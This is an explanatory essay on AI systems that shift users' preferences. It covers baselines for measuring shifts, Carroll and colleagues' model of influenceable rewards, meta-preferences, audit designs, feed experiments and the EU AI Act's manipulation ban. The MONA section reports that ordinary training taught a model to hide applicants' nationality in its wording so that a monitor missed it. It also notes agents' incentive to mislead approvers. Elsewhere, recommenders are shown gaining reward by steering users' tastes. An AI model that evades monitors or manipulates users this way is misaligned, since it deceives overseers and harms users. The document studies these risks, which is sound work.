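Suppose a user is becoming interested in chess through a friend. Her chance of clicking a chess video is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.6, and her chance of clicking a documentary will fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The company scores each item by adding her actual chance of clicking it to the chance that she would click it if she still had her initial preferences.

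| | Chess video | Documentary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score if her tastes change | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Score if they stay the same | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

The best available item scores 0.9 if she takes up chess and 1.0 if she doesn't, so a long-horizon recommender gains 0.1 per slot by putting her off chess, if it can. Without the penalty, it would do better if she took up chess, because it would get 0.6 clicks per slot instead of 0.5. A path-specific recommender gains nothing by putting her off, because its score assumes that her interest in chess develops as it would under the default.

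Carroll and colleagues can answer that this is why they also use the natural shift as a baseline. That helps if the forecast includes her new interest. If the forecast misses it, the penalised recommender is rewarded for keeping her on the course the company expected. A path-specific recommender with the same faulty forecast would serve her badly but would still gain nothing by steering her. Removing the incentive therefore has an advantage, even though both methods rely on a forecast of how she would have changed.

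### Short horizons for language-model agents

Language-model agents increasingly carry out tasks with many steps, and training them on the final result gives early steps credit for whatever they make possible later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove this incentive without making the agent short-sighted. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards each action for its immediate result, $r^I$, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, $r^A$:

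$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\left(r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i))\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$ and $\pi(s_i)$ is the action the agent takes. Rewards from later steps don't appear, so the agent's foresight has to come from the overseer, who judges the action without seeing how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control all of them.

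One of their experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model at the time, to assess invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality in ways a monitor didn't catch. For example, it described the same finances in more doubtful terms when the applicant was English instead of Welsh. With MONA, the model made about the best decisions possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference.

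The protection depended on keeping results out of the approval. When the researchers instead calculated approval by passing the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and checking how well the application did, the smuggling returned. A chatbot company would make a similar mistake if it based approval on whether users renewed their subscriptions a month later.

MONA could remove the incentive to make a user dependent today in order to get better ratings next month. It doesn't address flattery that gets a good rating immediately, and Farquhar and colleagues (2025) say it can't solve sycophancy. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval, which is a serious gap if that person is the user. MONA removes a reward for multi-step scheming but doesn't guarantee that the scheming stops, so a model that has picked up bad habits elsewhere may keep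 them. It may also reduce performance, since the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, and none of their experiments measured anyone's preferences.

### An experiment that could decide

Farquhar and colleagues (2022) say that stability is an empirical matter and a question of degree. The recommender simulations can't measure it, because their designers chose how the simulated users respond to what they see. A platform could measure it by randomly assigning new users to three recommenders for several months: one trained for long-run engagement, one trained to gain nothing by changing tastes, and one that picks at random. The first two would need to be about equally accurate, since accuracy alone can speed up drift. Researchers would offer every user the same choice between a documentary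 and an outrage clip before and after the trial.

If people who used the recommender without the incentive changed no more than those who saw random items, removing the incentive would be enough on that platform, at least for this kind of taste. If they changed nearly as much as people whose recommender was trained for engagement, the company would have to measure and penalise the shifts themselves. The researchers would also need separate results for people who leaned towards outrage at the start, because a recommender without the incentive would still show them outrage clips, and an average over all users could hide how much they changed.

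## Which baseline and whose preferences should judge a change

A platform that ran this trial would compare two of its recommenders with a third that picks at random. If the researchers compared them with a chronological feed instead, they could reach a different verdict from the same results. They can't avoid choosing a baseline by comparing people's tastes before and after the trial, because tastes also change for other reasons. The user of the video service went from a 0.3 to a 0.9 chance of clicking an outrage clip. To say how much of that change the recommender caused, the researchers have to say what would have happened otherwise.

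### Five baselines for the same ten clips

The distance formula values the ten clips at the tastes she has, which gives 6.9, and again at the tastes she would have had under the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a chronological feed, and she follows two channels that take turns to post, starting with a documentary. Her chance of clicking an outrage clip would be 0.3 in the first two slots, 0.4 in the next two, and so on up to 0.7 in the last two. These add up to 5.0, so the gap is 1.9. (Ten documentaries also earn 5.0 expected clicks, but that is a coincidence.)

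| Baseline | Value of the ten clips at baseline tastes | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her initial preferences | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| No platform, and she reads a book instead | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Chronological feed that alternates the two kinds | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Random recommender that shows clips half the time | About 5.2 | About 1.7 |
| A competitor that also shows ten clips | 6.9 | 0 |

The recommender behaves identically in every row.

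Initial preferences are the simplest baseline, but Carroll and colleagues (2023) object that people change without being manipulated, often for the better, as when a news service keeps someone informed. *Constructive Alignment* collects evidence that such change is common. People's priorities shift as they age, and hunger can alter their choices within hours. Choosing something can also make people like it more, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. An auditor who used initial preferences as the baseline would attribute all of these changes to the recommender. They would also miss a recommender that stopped someone from changing. If a user would have grown tired of outrage by spring but the recommender kept her interested, the auditor would measure no change.

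A random recommender baseline accounts for some ordinary change, but its picks come from the company's own catalogue. If outrage clips made up 90% of the catalogue, random picks would give her nearly the same taste for them, and the gap would shrink to about 0.2. The baseline also produces false alarms. Someone who discovers jazz and asks for more of it will develop a taste that random picks would rarely produce. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, consider it promising to penalise the wrong kind of shift but find this method inadequate, because people welcome some of the shifts that a recommender causes.

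Chronological feeds may be the most common baseline, and users on some platforms can choose one. But their effect depends on who posts most. If the outrage channel posted two clips after every documentary, the gap in the example would fall from 1.9 to 1.2. A chronological feed can also carry over the algorithm's earlier influence. In the experiment on X, users kept following activist accounts they had found through the algorithm, so a comparison with their chronological feed would miss that part of its effect. And if a recommender introduces someone to chess through a channel she doesn't follow, this baseline will count her new interest as induced, even if she is glad of it.

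Comparing a company with its competitors shows whether it is unusual, but misses anything the whole industry does. It can also count against a company that is unusually good. For example, if every rival showed outrage clips, a service that got its viewers interested in documentaries would stand out.

Comparing users with people who have no platform captures the most influences, including notifications and friends' posts as well as ranking. It therefore can't show which of these caused a change, and it also counts hobbies that people are glad to have found. The result depends on what users would do without the platform. If a user would otherwise watch a television channel that showed nothing but outrage, the comparison would show no difference. Her friends might also still use the platform and pass its influence on to her. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves the analysis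 from a single user to a whole population for related reasons, and studies how the structure of social ties affects the outcome.

The right baseline depends on the decision to be made. A company considering replacing its ranking algorithm needs to know what another algorithm would do with the same catalogue, while a school considering banning the app needs to know what its pupils would do without it. An auditor with no particular decision to make could measure the shift against several baselines, and a shift that is large against all of them is harder to explain away.

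The outrage clips and the algebra lessons have the same numbers, so they produce the same gaps under every baseline. A baseline helps to measure how much a system changed someone, but judging the change also requires deciding whether to use the person's preferences from before the change, those from after it, or some combination.

### A model in which the person changes too

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper by Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues, treats this as a formal problem. Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. Carroll and his co-authors add the person's "cognitive state", $\theta$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action can now change the world and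 the person together:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The transition probability is the probability of the next world state, $s_{t+1}$, and the person's next cognitive state, $\theta_{t+1}$, given the current states and the action $a_t$. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, which scores every action the system might take, including those it would take when the person is in a different cognitive state. A person can therefore object today to something she would enjoy next year.

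In the main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He becomes a conspiracy theorist if the system shows them to him and stops being one if it leaves him alone.

| | System leaves Bob alone | System shows conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score from Bob as he is naturally | 10 | −100 |
| Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system acts in three rounds, and Bob scores each action by the preferences he has at that moment. Showing him conspiracy theories every round scores −100, 100 and 100, for a total of 100. Leaving him alone scores 10 each round, for a total of 30. A system trained on the total will therefore show him conspiracy theories. With only two rounds, it would leave him alone, because the totals would be 0 and 20. If Bob scored all three rounds by his original preferences, the conspiracy theories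 would total −300 and the system would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues (2024) call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best according to every version of the person that the system could bring about.

Scoring the first round at −1,000, to reflect a dread of becoming a conspiracy theorist, would only delay the problem, because conversion would still give the higher total from the thirteenth round. Bob could choose an even lower number for longer sessions, but the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response. Adding the scores together assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale, and nothing in the model guarantees that they do.

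### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Carroll and his co-authors compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. The table groups them by whose preferences they use, and its third column assumes three rounds with Bob starting in his natural state.

| Objective | Who scores each action | Effect on Bob | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Can hold people to old preferences |
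| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, added up | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for this action only | Leaves him alone | Ignores later costs |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how she changes | Leaves him alone | Rules out wanted influence |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Gives almost free rein to influence |
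| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't aim for anything better than that course |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the version | Designers must say which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Under ParetoUD, the system chooses among "unambiguously desirable" (UD) policies, which every version of the person rates at least as highly as the system doing nothing. It picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another (the "Pareto" part).

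Under most of the objectives, the system leaves Bob alone, but they fail in other examples. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and drifts away from the theories by chance, a system that optimizes initial reward will draw him back, even though he no longer wants that. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to dislike it. Natural shifts reward leads to the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had left him alone.

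A myopic system protects Bob because its first step would lower its immediate reward. Clickbait, however, gets a good reaction at once and only later leaves the reader disillusioned with the service, so a myopic system keeps serving it to anyone who still trusts the service.

Carroll and colleagues judge that two objectives avoid every clearly bad result in their paper's five worked examples, but these objectives do so mostly by selecting inaction. The constrained version selects it in all five examples, and ParetoUD in four (counting ordinary news as inaction in the clickbait example). For a company that wants to sell a tutor or a therapy chatbot, following either objective would nearly amount to not building the product.

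Current training methods resemble some of the riskier objectives. Training a recommender on total clicks is close to using real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings of its finished replies resembles using final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Carroll and colleagues' examples are tiny and use invented scores, so they don't show how often real systems would fail in these ways. They do show that each objective can fail even when designers know exactly what every version of a person wants, so better measurement of preferences would not be enough to solve the problem.

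### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. After she has exercised, she scores it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she'll be too tired to want it.

Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but an objective that depends only on the scores and the effects of actions must treat both the same. Carroll and colleagues argue that this information can't determine whether nudging Diana is right. They don't insist that it is, since she may have good reason to want to be left in peace.

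A designer could reply that a fuller description would distinguish the two cases, because Bob's new beliefs are probably false and Diana's new energy is real. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete but doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant from people and write it into a reward. The designer of a general-purpose assistant would have to do this for every hobby, political view and friendship the assistant might affect.

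### Asking people how they want to change

A designer could ask the person how she wants her preferences to change, instead of choosing which version of her should judge the change. Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their preferences. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't may click on the same things as someone who enjoys it without regret. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. A recommender that helped him would shift his tastes away from every baseline in the table above, but he would welcome the change.

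Ashton and Franklin distinguish several things a designer could ask about people's preferences. A person can disapprove of a taste without wanting to lose it, so disapproval alone does not show that they want help changing it. People also care how their preferences change. Someone who hates mushrooms might be happy to learn to like them through good recipes, but not through advertisements that made him feel unsophisticated.

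They suggest that a recommender that can predict how an item will affect someone should ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. A user whose record suggests a love of 1970s musicals could correct this, and the recommender would treat the record as an anomaly. This kind of consent requires accurate predictions, which the learned user model in Carroll and colleagues (2022) didn't always provide.

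Checking whether a service gave a user what she wanted from it may be easier than deciding which of her tastes is authentic. If she says she wants to relax for half an hour, an auditor can check whether ten outrage clips relaxed her. But people revise their goals. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to disregard those instructions and order a burger.

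Alice is entitled to change her mind, and an assistant that never let her would be overbearing. But suppose the assistant had learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Then it would have partly caused her new request. A record of what the assistant said between the two requests would help distinguish this case from an ordinary change of mind, whereas her stated goal alone would not.

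### Endorsement before and after

Another approach is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad they changed. Carroll and colleagues (2024) attribute a version of this to L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, who hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement. The student who has come to enjoy algebra passes this test, but so does Bob, who is delighted because he thinks he knows the truth about everything. A sufficiently effective manipulator would always pass, because changing what someone wants also changes how she judges the change.

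The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies, as they report it, that the person must approve of the change both before and after it. Bob's conversion fails because he opposed it beforehand. The mushroom-hater passes if he is still pleased once he has the taste. Diana's case is harder. The score she gives while tired would rule out the nudge, but Pettigrew asks for an overall judgement that gives weight to what a person values at other times. Tired Diana might dislike the nudge and still think, on balance, that the trainer should give it.

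A system can induce prior approval too. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could first change someone's meta-preferences and then change her preferences with her approval, and they don't know how easy this would be. They cite work suggesting that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may make someone want a burger without weakening her wish to be healthy, whereas a serious illness may change what she wants for her life. This stability offers some protection against a single session of recommendations, but less against a chatbot that someone talks to every evening for years.

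Researchers can make induced approval less likely by changing when and how they ask. They could record people's preferences before they first use the system, and ask again after several weeks without it. They could also explain what the system did before asking people to judge it, as Smith and colleagues did. The answers would still be fallible, because the questions can shape what people say they want. *Constructive Alignment* cites the finding that patients favour a treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

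Recent work adds conditions on how the change came about. *Constructive Alignment* requires reflective endorsement, but also that people's values stay coherent and grounded in evidence as they develop, that there be limits on manipulation, and that the influence leave people more capable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which of a person's moral preferences an AI system should follow when they differ over time. It suggests following a change that reflects well-formed preferences, but perhaps disregarding one if the person had stopped considering all the information in front of her. Under this approach, a student who likes algebra because she now understands it has changed legitimately, while a viewer who likes outrage because it kept appearing has a weaker claim to legitimate change, even if both are content. A click log doesn't record deliberation, so a company would need other evidence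 of how the change happened.

### Wishes that a system should refuse

Another difficulty with respecting meta-preferences is that some of them are bad. A man might ask a chatbot to help him stop feeling guilty about frightening his children. He wants the change now and would probably endorse it later, so the change passes the test of approval before and after.

A defender of meta-preferences can say that the chatbot should refuse because of the harm to the children, and that agreeing would be wrong but wouldn't manipulate him. But then someone must decide which requests to refuse, and asking people was supposed to spare designers such decisions. Still, a company that only refuses requests has less power over people than one that picks their preferences.

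The case is different if a woman asks for help to stop missing her friends because her partner disapproves of them. It is doubtful that this wish is her own. *Constructive Alignment* points to feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about matters such as obedience and standing up for themselves, and to the distinction in medical ethics between autonomous preferences and those formed under coercion or illness. A chatbot could first ask her about the partner. But every wish has social causes, so a company would need evidence of pressure in the particular case before setting a wish aside.

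### The tutor

One way to avoid sorting good changes from bad is to count any deliberate change to someone's preferences as manipulation. Under this rule, nobody has to weigh a person's earlier preferences against their later ones or decide whether outrage is bad for people, and a company can't defend a change by saying that its users are happy.

The strict rule creates a difficulty when a student hires a tutor to make her like algebra. The tutor plans every lesson to change what she wants, and he might not explain his methods. Under the rule he is manipulating her, although he is doing exactly what she asked.

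Someone who holds the strict view could accept the result and use "manipulation" as a neutral word, as engineers do when they say a robot arm manipulates a cup. An auditor who found manipulation would then still have to work out whether anything was wrong.

Ashton and Franklin come close to the strict view when they say that manipulation might be described as an outside party deliberately changing a person's preferences, whether or not the person knows about it. But they also contrast manipulation with self-development and say that it happens without the person's permission. By that criterion, the tutor isn't manipulating the student, because the student asked for the change. The video service is different because the outrage viewer didn't ask for the change, even though the student's click record could match the viewer's exactly.

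Requiring permission makes the rule too strict in some cases. Someone who plays a friend a record, hoping she will come to love jazz, is deliberately trying to change her tastes, usually without asking. Most people wouldn't call this manipulation, perhaps because she can easily say that she'd rather hear something else. Schoolchildren seldom ask to learn algebra, so parents and schools have to give permission for them.

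Permission also has limits. The student asked to like algebra, and her request wouldn't cover the tutor using the lessons to make her dependent on him or want his more expensive course. She can also withdraw her permission, so the tutor must not make her unwilling to leave. Similarly, a user who accepts terms of service that mention personalisation agrees to receive videos that suit her tastes, but she hasn't agreed to let the platform change those tastes.

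## What auditors and regulators can establish

Suppose the viewer of outrage clips complains to a regulator that the video service changed her tastes without asking her. The regulator can read the terms of service in an afternoon, but finding out what the recommender did to her takes much longer, because the company holds the training objective, the model and the record of what she saw. Nobody has a record of what she would have come to like without the recommender.

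### Four kinds of study

Carroll and colleagues (2023) sort studies of manipulation by whether the system is deployed or simulated, and whether the people it influences are real or simulated. A live audit studies real people using a deployed system. A sock-puppet audit uses automated accounts in place of people on a deployed system. A laboratory user study gives real people a system the researchers built or set up, and a laboratory simulation simulates both the system and the people. The table shows how serious they consider nine difficulties for each type of study. A dash means the difficulty doesn't apply.

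| Difficulty | Live audit | Sock-puppet audit | Laboratory user study | Laboratory simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of realism | Low | High | High | High |
| Ethics | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Access to the system | High | High | – | – |
| Legal risk | Medium | High | – | – |
| Scale | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Time | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Measuring the change | High | Low | High | Low |
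| Choosing a baseline | High | – | High | – |
| Causal attribution | High | – | High | – |

Only the live audit is realistic, but it rates high on six of the other eight difficulties. Access is hard to get because a company gains little by letting outsiders look for manipulation. Tastes may take months to change, and the cause of a change is hard to identify because a system may persuade, pressure and manipulate the same person at once. Research on real people also raises an ethical problem, since testing whether outrage clips give people a taste for outrage means showing the clips to people who may not want that taste. A study that discovers a new weakness in how people decide could also help others exploit it.

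Sock-puppet audits avoid harming anyone, but they usually break a platform's user agreement, so the researchers risk being sued. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two such audits of YouTube. In one, researchers used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube's recommendations direct right-wing users to extreme content. The other gave its accounts the browsing histories of real people and found that the recommendations quickly stopped reflecting an extremist history once the account switched to moderate videos. Audits like these can establish what a recommender offers to an account with a given history, but not whether anybody's preferences changed, because automated accounts have no preferences.

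Most of the chatbot experiments described so far, including Google DeepMind's, are laboratory user studies. The researchers know the chatbot's aim because they wrote it into the instructions, so the results don't show that a deployed chatbot has such an aim. Simulations allow cleaner comparisons, but they rely on assumptions about how users respond.

### The evidence each criterion needs

An auditor's choice of criterion determines which records to ask for.

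| Criterion | What the auditor needs | What an outsider can usually get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incentive | The training objective, the training data and the rule for choosing among retrained models | Public statements about the objective |
| Intent | The model's internals, or the means to retrain it under changed conditions | For chatbots, replies to edited prompts |
| Covertness | What users understand, and a correct account of the system to check it against | Survey answers |
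| Harm | People's preferences over time, and an estimate of their course without the system | Repeated surveys of volunteers |
| Conduct and effects | Conversations from ordinary use, and random assignment | Test conversations and experiments with volunteers |

The incentive criterion may be the easiest to apply from inside the company, where one document could show whether the video service trains its recommender on immediate clicks or on the total over a session. It is one of the hardest to apply from outside, because no survey of users can reveal the training objective.

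Sometimes even the company lacks the evidence. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who points out that firms using personalised marketing generate so many versions of their material that they may be unable to monitor them all or recover them later. If the video service doesn't store the selection it offered at each step, nobody can reconstruct what the viewer chose from. Requiring companies to keep these records would help every kind of audit, whichever definition of manipulation a court adopts.

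Personalisation also removes the protection of public scrutiny. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, observes that many shoppers know why a shop charges $9.99 instead of $10, because everyone sees the same price and journalists have written about it. When a system tailors a message to one person, the public doesn't see it and can't notice the pattern.

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. They could use click records obtained this way to train a user model like the one in Carroll and colleagues (2022). But the records would lack random assignment unless the platform had run its own experiment.

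### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment on a feed usually compares the average answers of two groups. Researchers express the difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread. The number of people needed in each group, $n$, depends on the smallest difference, $d$, that they want to detect:

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

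The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided 5% significance level, which limits false alarms. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size $d$ if there is one. Because $d$ is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
| --- | --- |
| 0.20 | About 400 |
| 0.12 | About 1,100 |
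| 0.05 | About 6,300 |
| 0.02 | About 39,000 |

A difference of 0.02 standard deviations is tiny for an individual but can matter on a large platform. If the views of 100 million users follow a bell curve, moving everyone by that amount carries about 800,000 of them across the midpoint.

The same average can also come from a large effect on a few people. If 2% of users shift by a full standard deviation and the rest don't change, the average difference is again 0.02, and an auditor needs about 39,000 people per group to detect it. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained targeted a group of this size. An auditor who knew who was susceptible, and recruited only them, could detect the shift with fewer than 20 people per group. But the chatbot had learned in training which cues to look for, and an auditor starts without that knowledge.

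If people's answers before and after the study have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers reduces the number of participants needed from 6,300 to about 2,300. This is another reason to ask people about their preferences before they start using a system. But if 15% of the people assigned to a new feed never use it, the measured effect shrinks by 15% and the number of participants needed rises by about 38%.

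These are large samples for outside researchers. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the polling company YouGov contacted 13,265 people, and 4,965 completed the study. A platform with 100 million users could fill two groups of 39,000 with fewer than one in a thousand of its users.

### What experiments on feeds have found

The best-known experiments on feeds come from a collaboration between Meta and independent academics during the 2020 US election. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). Gauthier and colleagues later ran their experiment on X without the company's help, as did Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), who reordered people's feeds with a browser extension (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape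 Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). Liu and colleagues built their own copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real YouTube videos.

| Study | What the researchers changed | People | Length | Effect on attitudes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess and colleagues | Replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one | Consenting Facebook and Instagram users | Three months | None detected |
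| Gauthier and colleagues | Assigned an algorithmic or chronological feed on X | 4,965 | Seven weeks | 0.12 standard deviations when switched on, none detected when switched off |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Moved hostile political posts up or down on X | 1,256 | Seven days, after a three-day baseline | About 2 points out of 100 in warmth towards the other party |
| Liu and colleagues | Made video recommendations more one-sided | 8,883 across four experiments | About 23 minutes of viewing | Little or none |

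Guess and colleagues found that users given a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change. Another experiment from the same collaboration, which reduced what people saw from like-minded sources, also found no effect on polarisation. In the *Nature* commentary *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) concludes that the results show the limits of changing news-feed algorithms to reduce polarisation.

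That conclusion concerns removing the algorithm, and Gauthier and colleagues found on X that a test of removal can miss the influence the algorithm has already had. About 1,200 of their participants began on the chronological feed and about 3,800 on the algorithmic one. Judging by the reported statistics, a move back in the liberal direction of more than about 0.03 standard deviations is unlikely in the second group, so the lack of an effect there isn't just due to a small sample. However, people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a desire for control, and so may react differently to the same posts.

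Gauthier and colleagues also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. The algorithmic feed showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, posts from political activists 27% more often, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had several times as many likes. An auditor can measure these differences without access to the algorithm's code.

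Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower idea, that hostile political posts make people colder towards their opponents. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and a post expressing at least four counted as hostile. One treatment group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and warmed to the other party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Another saw 23% more and cooled by 2.5 points. These estimates are quite uncertain, and the first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points. In surveys placed within the feed, anger fell by about 5 points in the first group and rose by about 5 in the second, but no effect on emotions remained in the survey after the study.

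The researchers compare the changes in warmth to about three years of rising partisan animosity in the United States. This comparison makes the effect of a single week sound lasting, but the study didn't test whether it lasted. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert adds that the experiment took place in the most heated phase of the 2024 election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

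In three experiments, Liu and colleagues showed people an opening video on gun control or the minimum wage and then let them choose what to watch next. After each video, the balanced recommender offered two videos on the same side as the last one and two on the other, while the slanted recommender offered three and one. The slant changed what people watched; for example, the share of liberal videos that conservatives chose was 12 percentage points lower with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones. Attitudes hardly changed, although the experiments could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. The main exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 among some groups in one experiment. A fourth experiment assigned people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, which also had no detectable polarising effect.

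This is good evidence against the claim that a single session of one-sided recommendations radicalises most viewers. The slanted recommender was more one-sided than YouTube's own, and the viewing time was far longer than the median of 101 seconds that Liu and colleagues found in comparable persuasion experiments. It is much weaker evidence about a viewer who opens the app every evening for a year, and Liu and colleagues leave open the possibility of effects on small, vulnerable groups.

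### Why these results don't identify manipulation

Piccardi and colleagues' two treatments make the difficulty unusually clear. Both changed people's feelings by a similar amount, and both did so by quietly reordering posts. Across the experiment, 74% of participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience. If the hidden reordering that made people colder was manipulative, then on a test of covertness the reordering that made them warmer was too. Someone who objects only to the first is relying on a judgement about harm, which the measurements don't supply. (The participants had agreed to take part in an experiment, so neither treatment is quite like a platform doing the same thing unasked.)

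The results also leave the system's incentives uncertain. X's algorithm may favour conservative activists because their posts attract clicks, because someone at the company adjusted it, or because of how such accounts write and share posts. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found that the platform's algorithm already prioritised right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. This makes a recent decision by the owner a less complete explanation, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

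Piccardi and colleagues provide a little evidence about incentives. In their data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than other political ones. Training a recommender on engagement would therefore lead it to show more politics, and more hostility along with it, but wouldn't obviously lead it to favor hostile posts over other political ones. The analysis was exploratory, and the experiment was too small to rule out slight differences in how often people shared posts.

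Most of these studies measured beliefs, feelings towards parties and opinions about policy. The closest any came to measuring a preference was Gauthier and colleagues' question about which policy areas should have priority. Switching the algorithm on moved people's answers 0.11 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but even that shift may reflect a new belief, such as that crime is rising, rather than a changed preference.

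### The EU prohibition, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. Franklin and colleagues examine the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which the final text closely follows. To apply the ban, a regulator must establish a technique, an objective or effect, a distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

The system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and Cohen criticised it for targeting hidden content when the usual problem is hidden intent. An image flashed too briefly to see is hidden content, whereas a tobacco company that pays influencers to show cigarettes in posts for teenagers hides only its intent. Subliminal techniques are also hard to prove, because the manipulator is unlikely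 to confess and an image that a viewer has noticed is arguably no longer subliminal.

The later wording covers the tobacco company. It fits the outrage clips less well, because the viewer sees every clip and perhaps nobody at the video service had the purpose of changing her. Franklin and colleagues would look for purpose in the system's own behaviour. They also favour reading "subliminal" broadly, to include any technique if a person is unlikely to notice how it works or how it affects her values. Almost every recommender would then qualify, so the other elements would have to separate harmless systems from harmful ones.

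Either the objective or the effect is enough, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the Commission's February 2025 guidelines. But the description of the technique still includes the word "purposefully", so a company could concede that its recommender had the effect and still deny using a prohibited technique to produce it.

**Distortion of behaviour.** The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so causes a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Franklin and colleagues object that this leaves out preferences. A system could change what someone wants now and affect their behaviour only much later. Suppose the outrage clips change the viewer's tastes in spring, and in autumn she subscribes to an angry news channel. She may understand the price and the content well, so her decision looks informed. Franklin and colleagues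 propose extending the ban to systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences.

Their definition of an informed decision also has a weakness. It requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence and the absence of manipulation. The last requirement means that every manipulative technique impairs informed decisions by definition, so the regulator no longer has to prove anything under this element.

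Even a larger experiment can't show which individuals meet the requirement of having taken a decision "they would not otherwise have taken". In Gauthier and colleagues' study, 25.2% of those switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the algorithm moved nobody away from this opinion, about 22 of every 100 people who held it after being switched did so because of the switch. The data don't show which 22, and any one of the 100 would more likely than not have held the opinion anyway. A regulator acting on behalf of a whole group could use such a figure, but it would be much less helpful to a single user bringing her own case.

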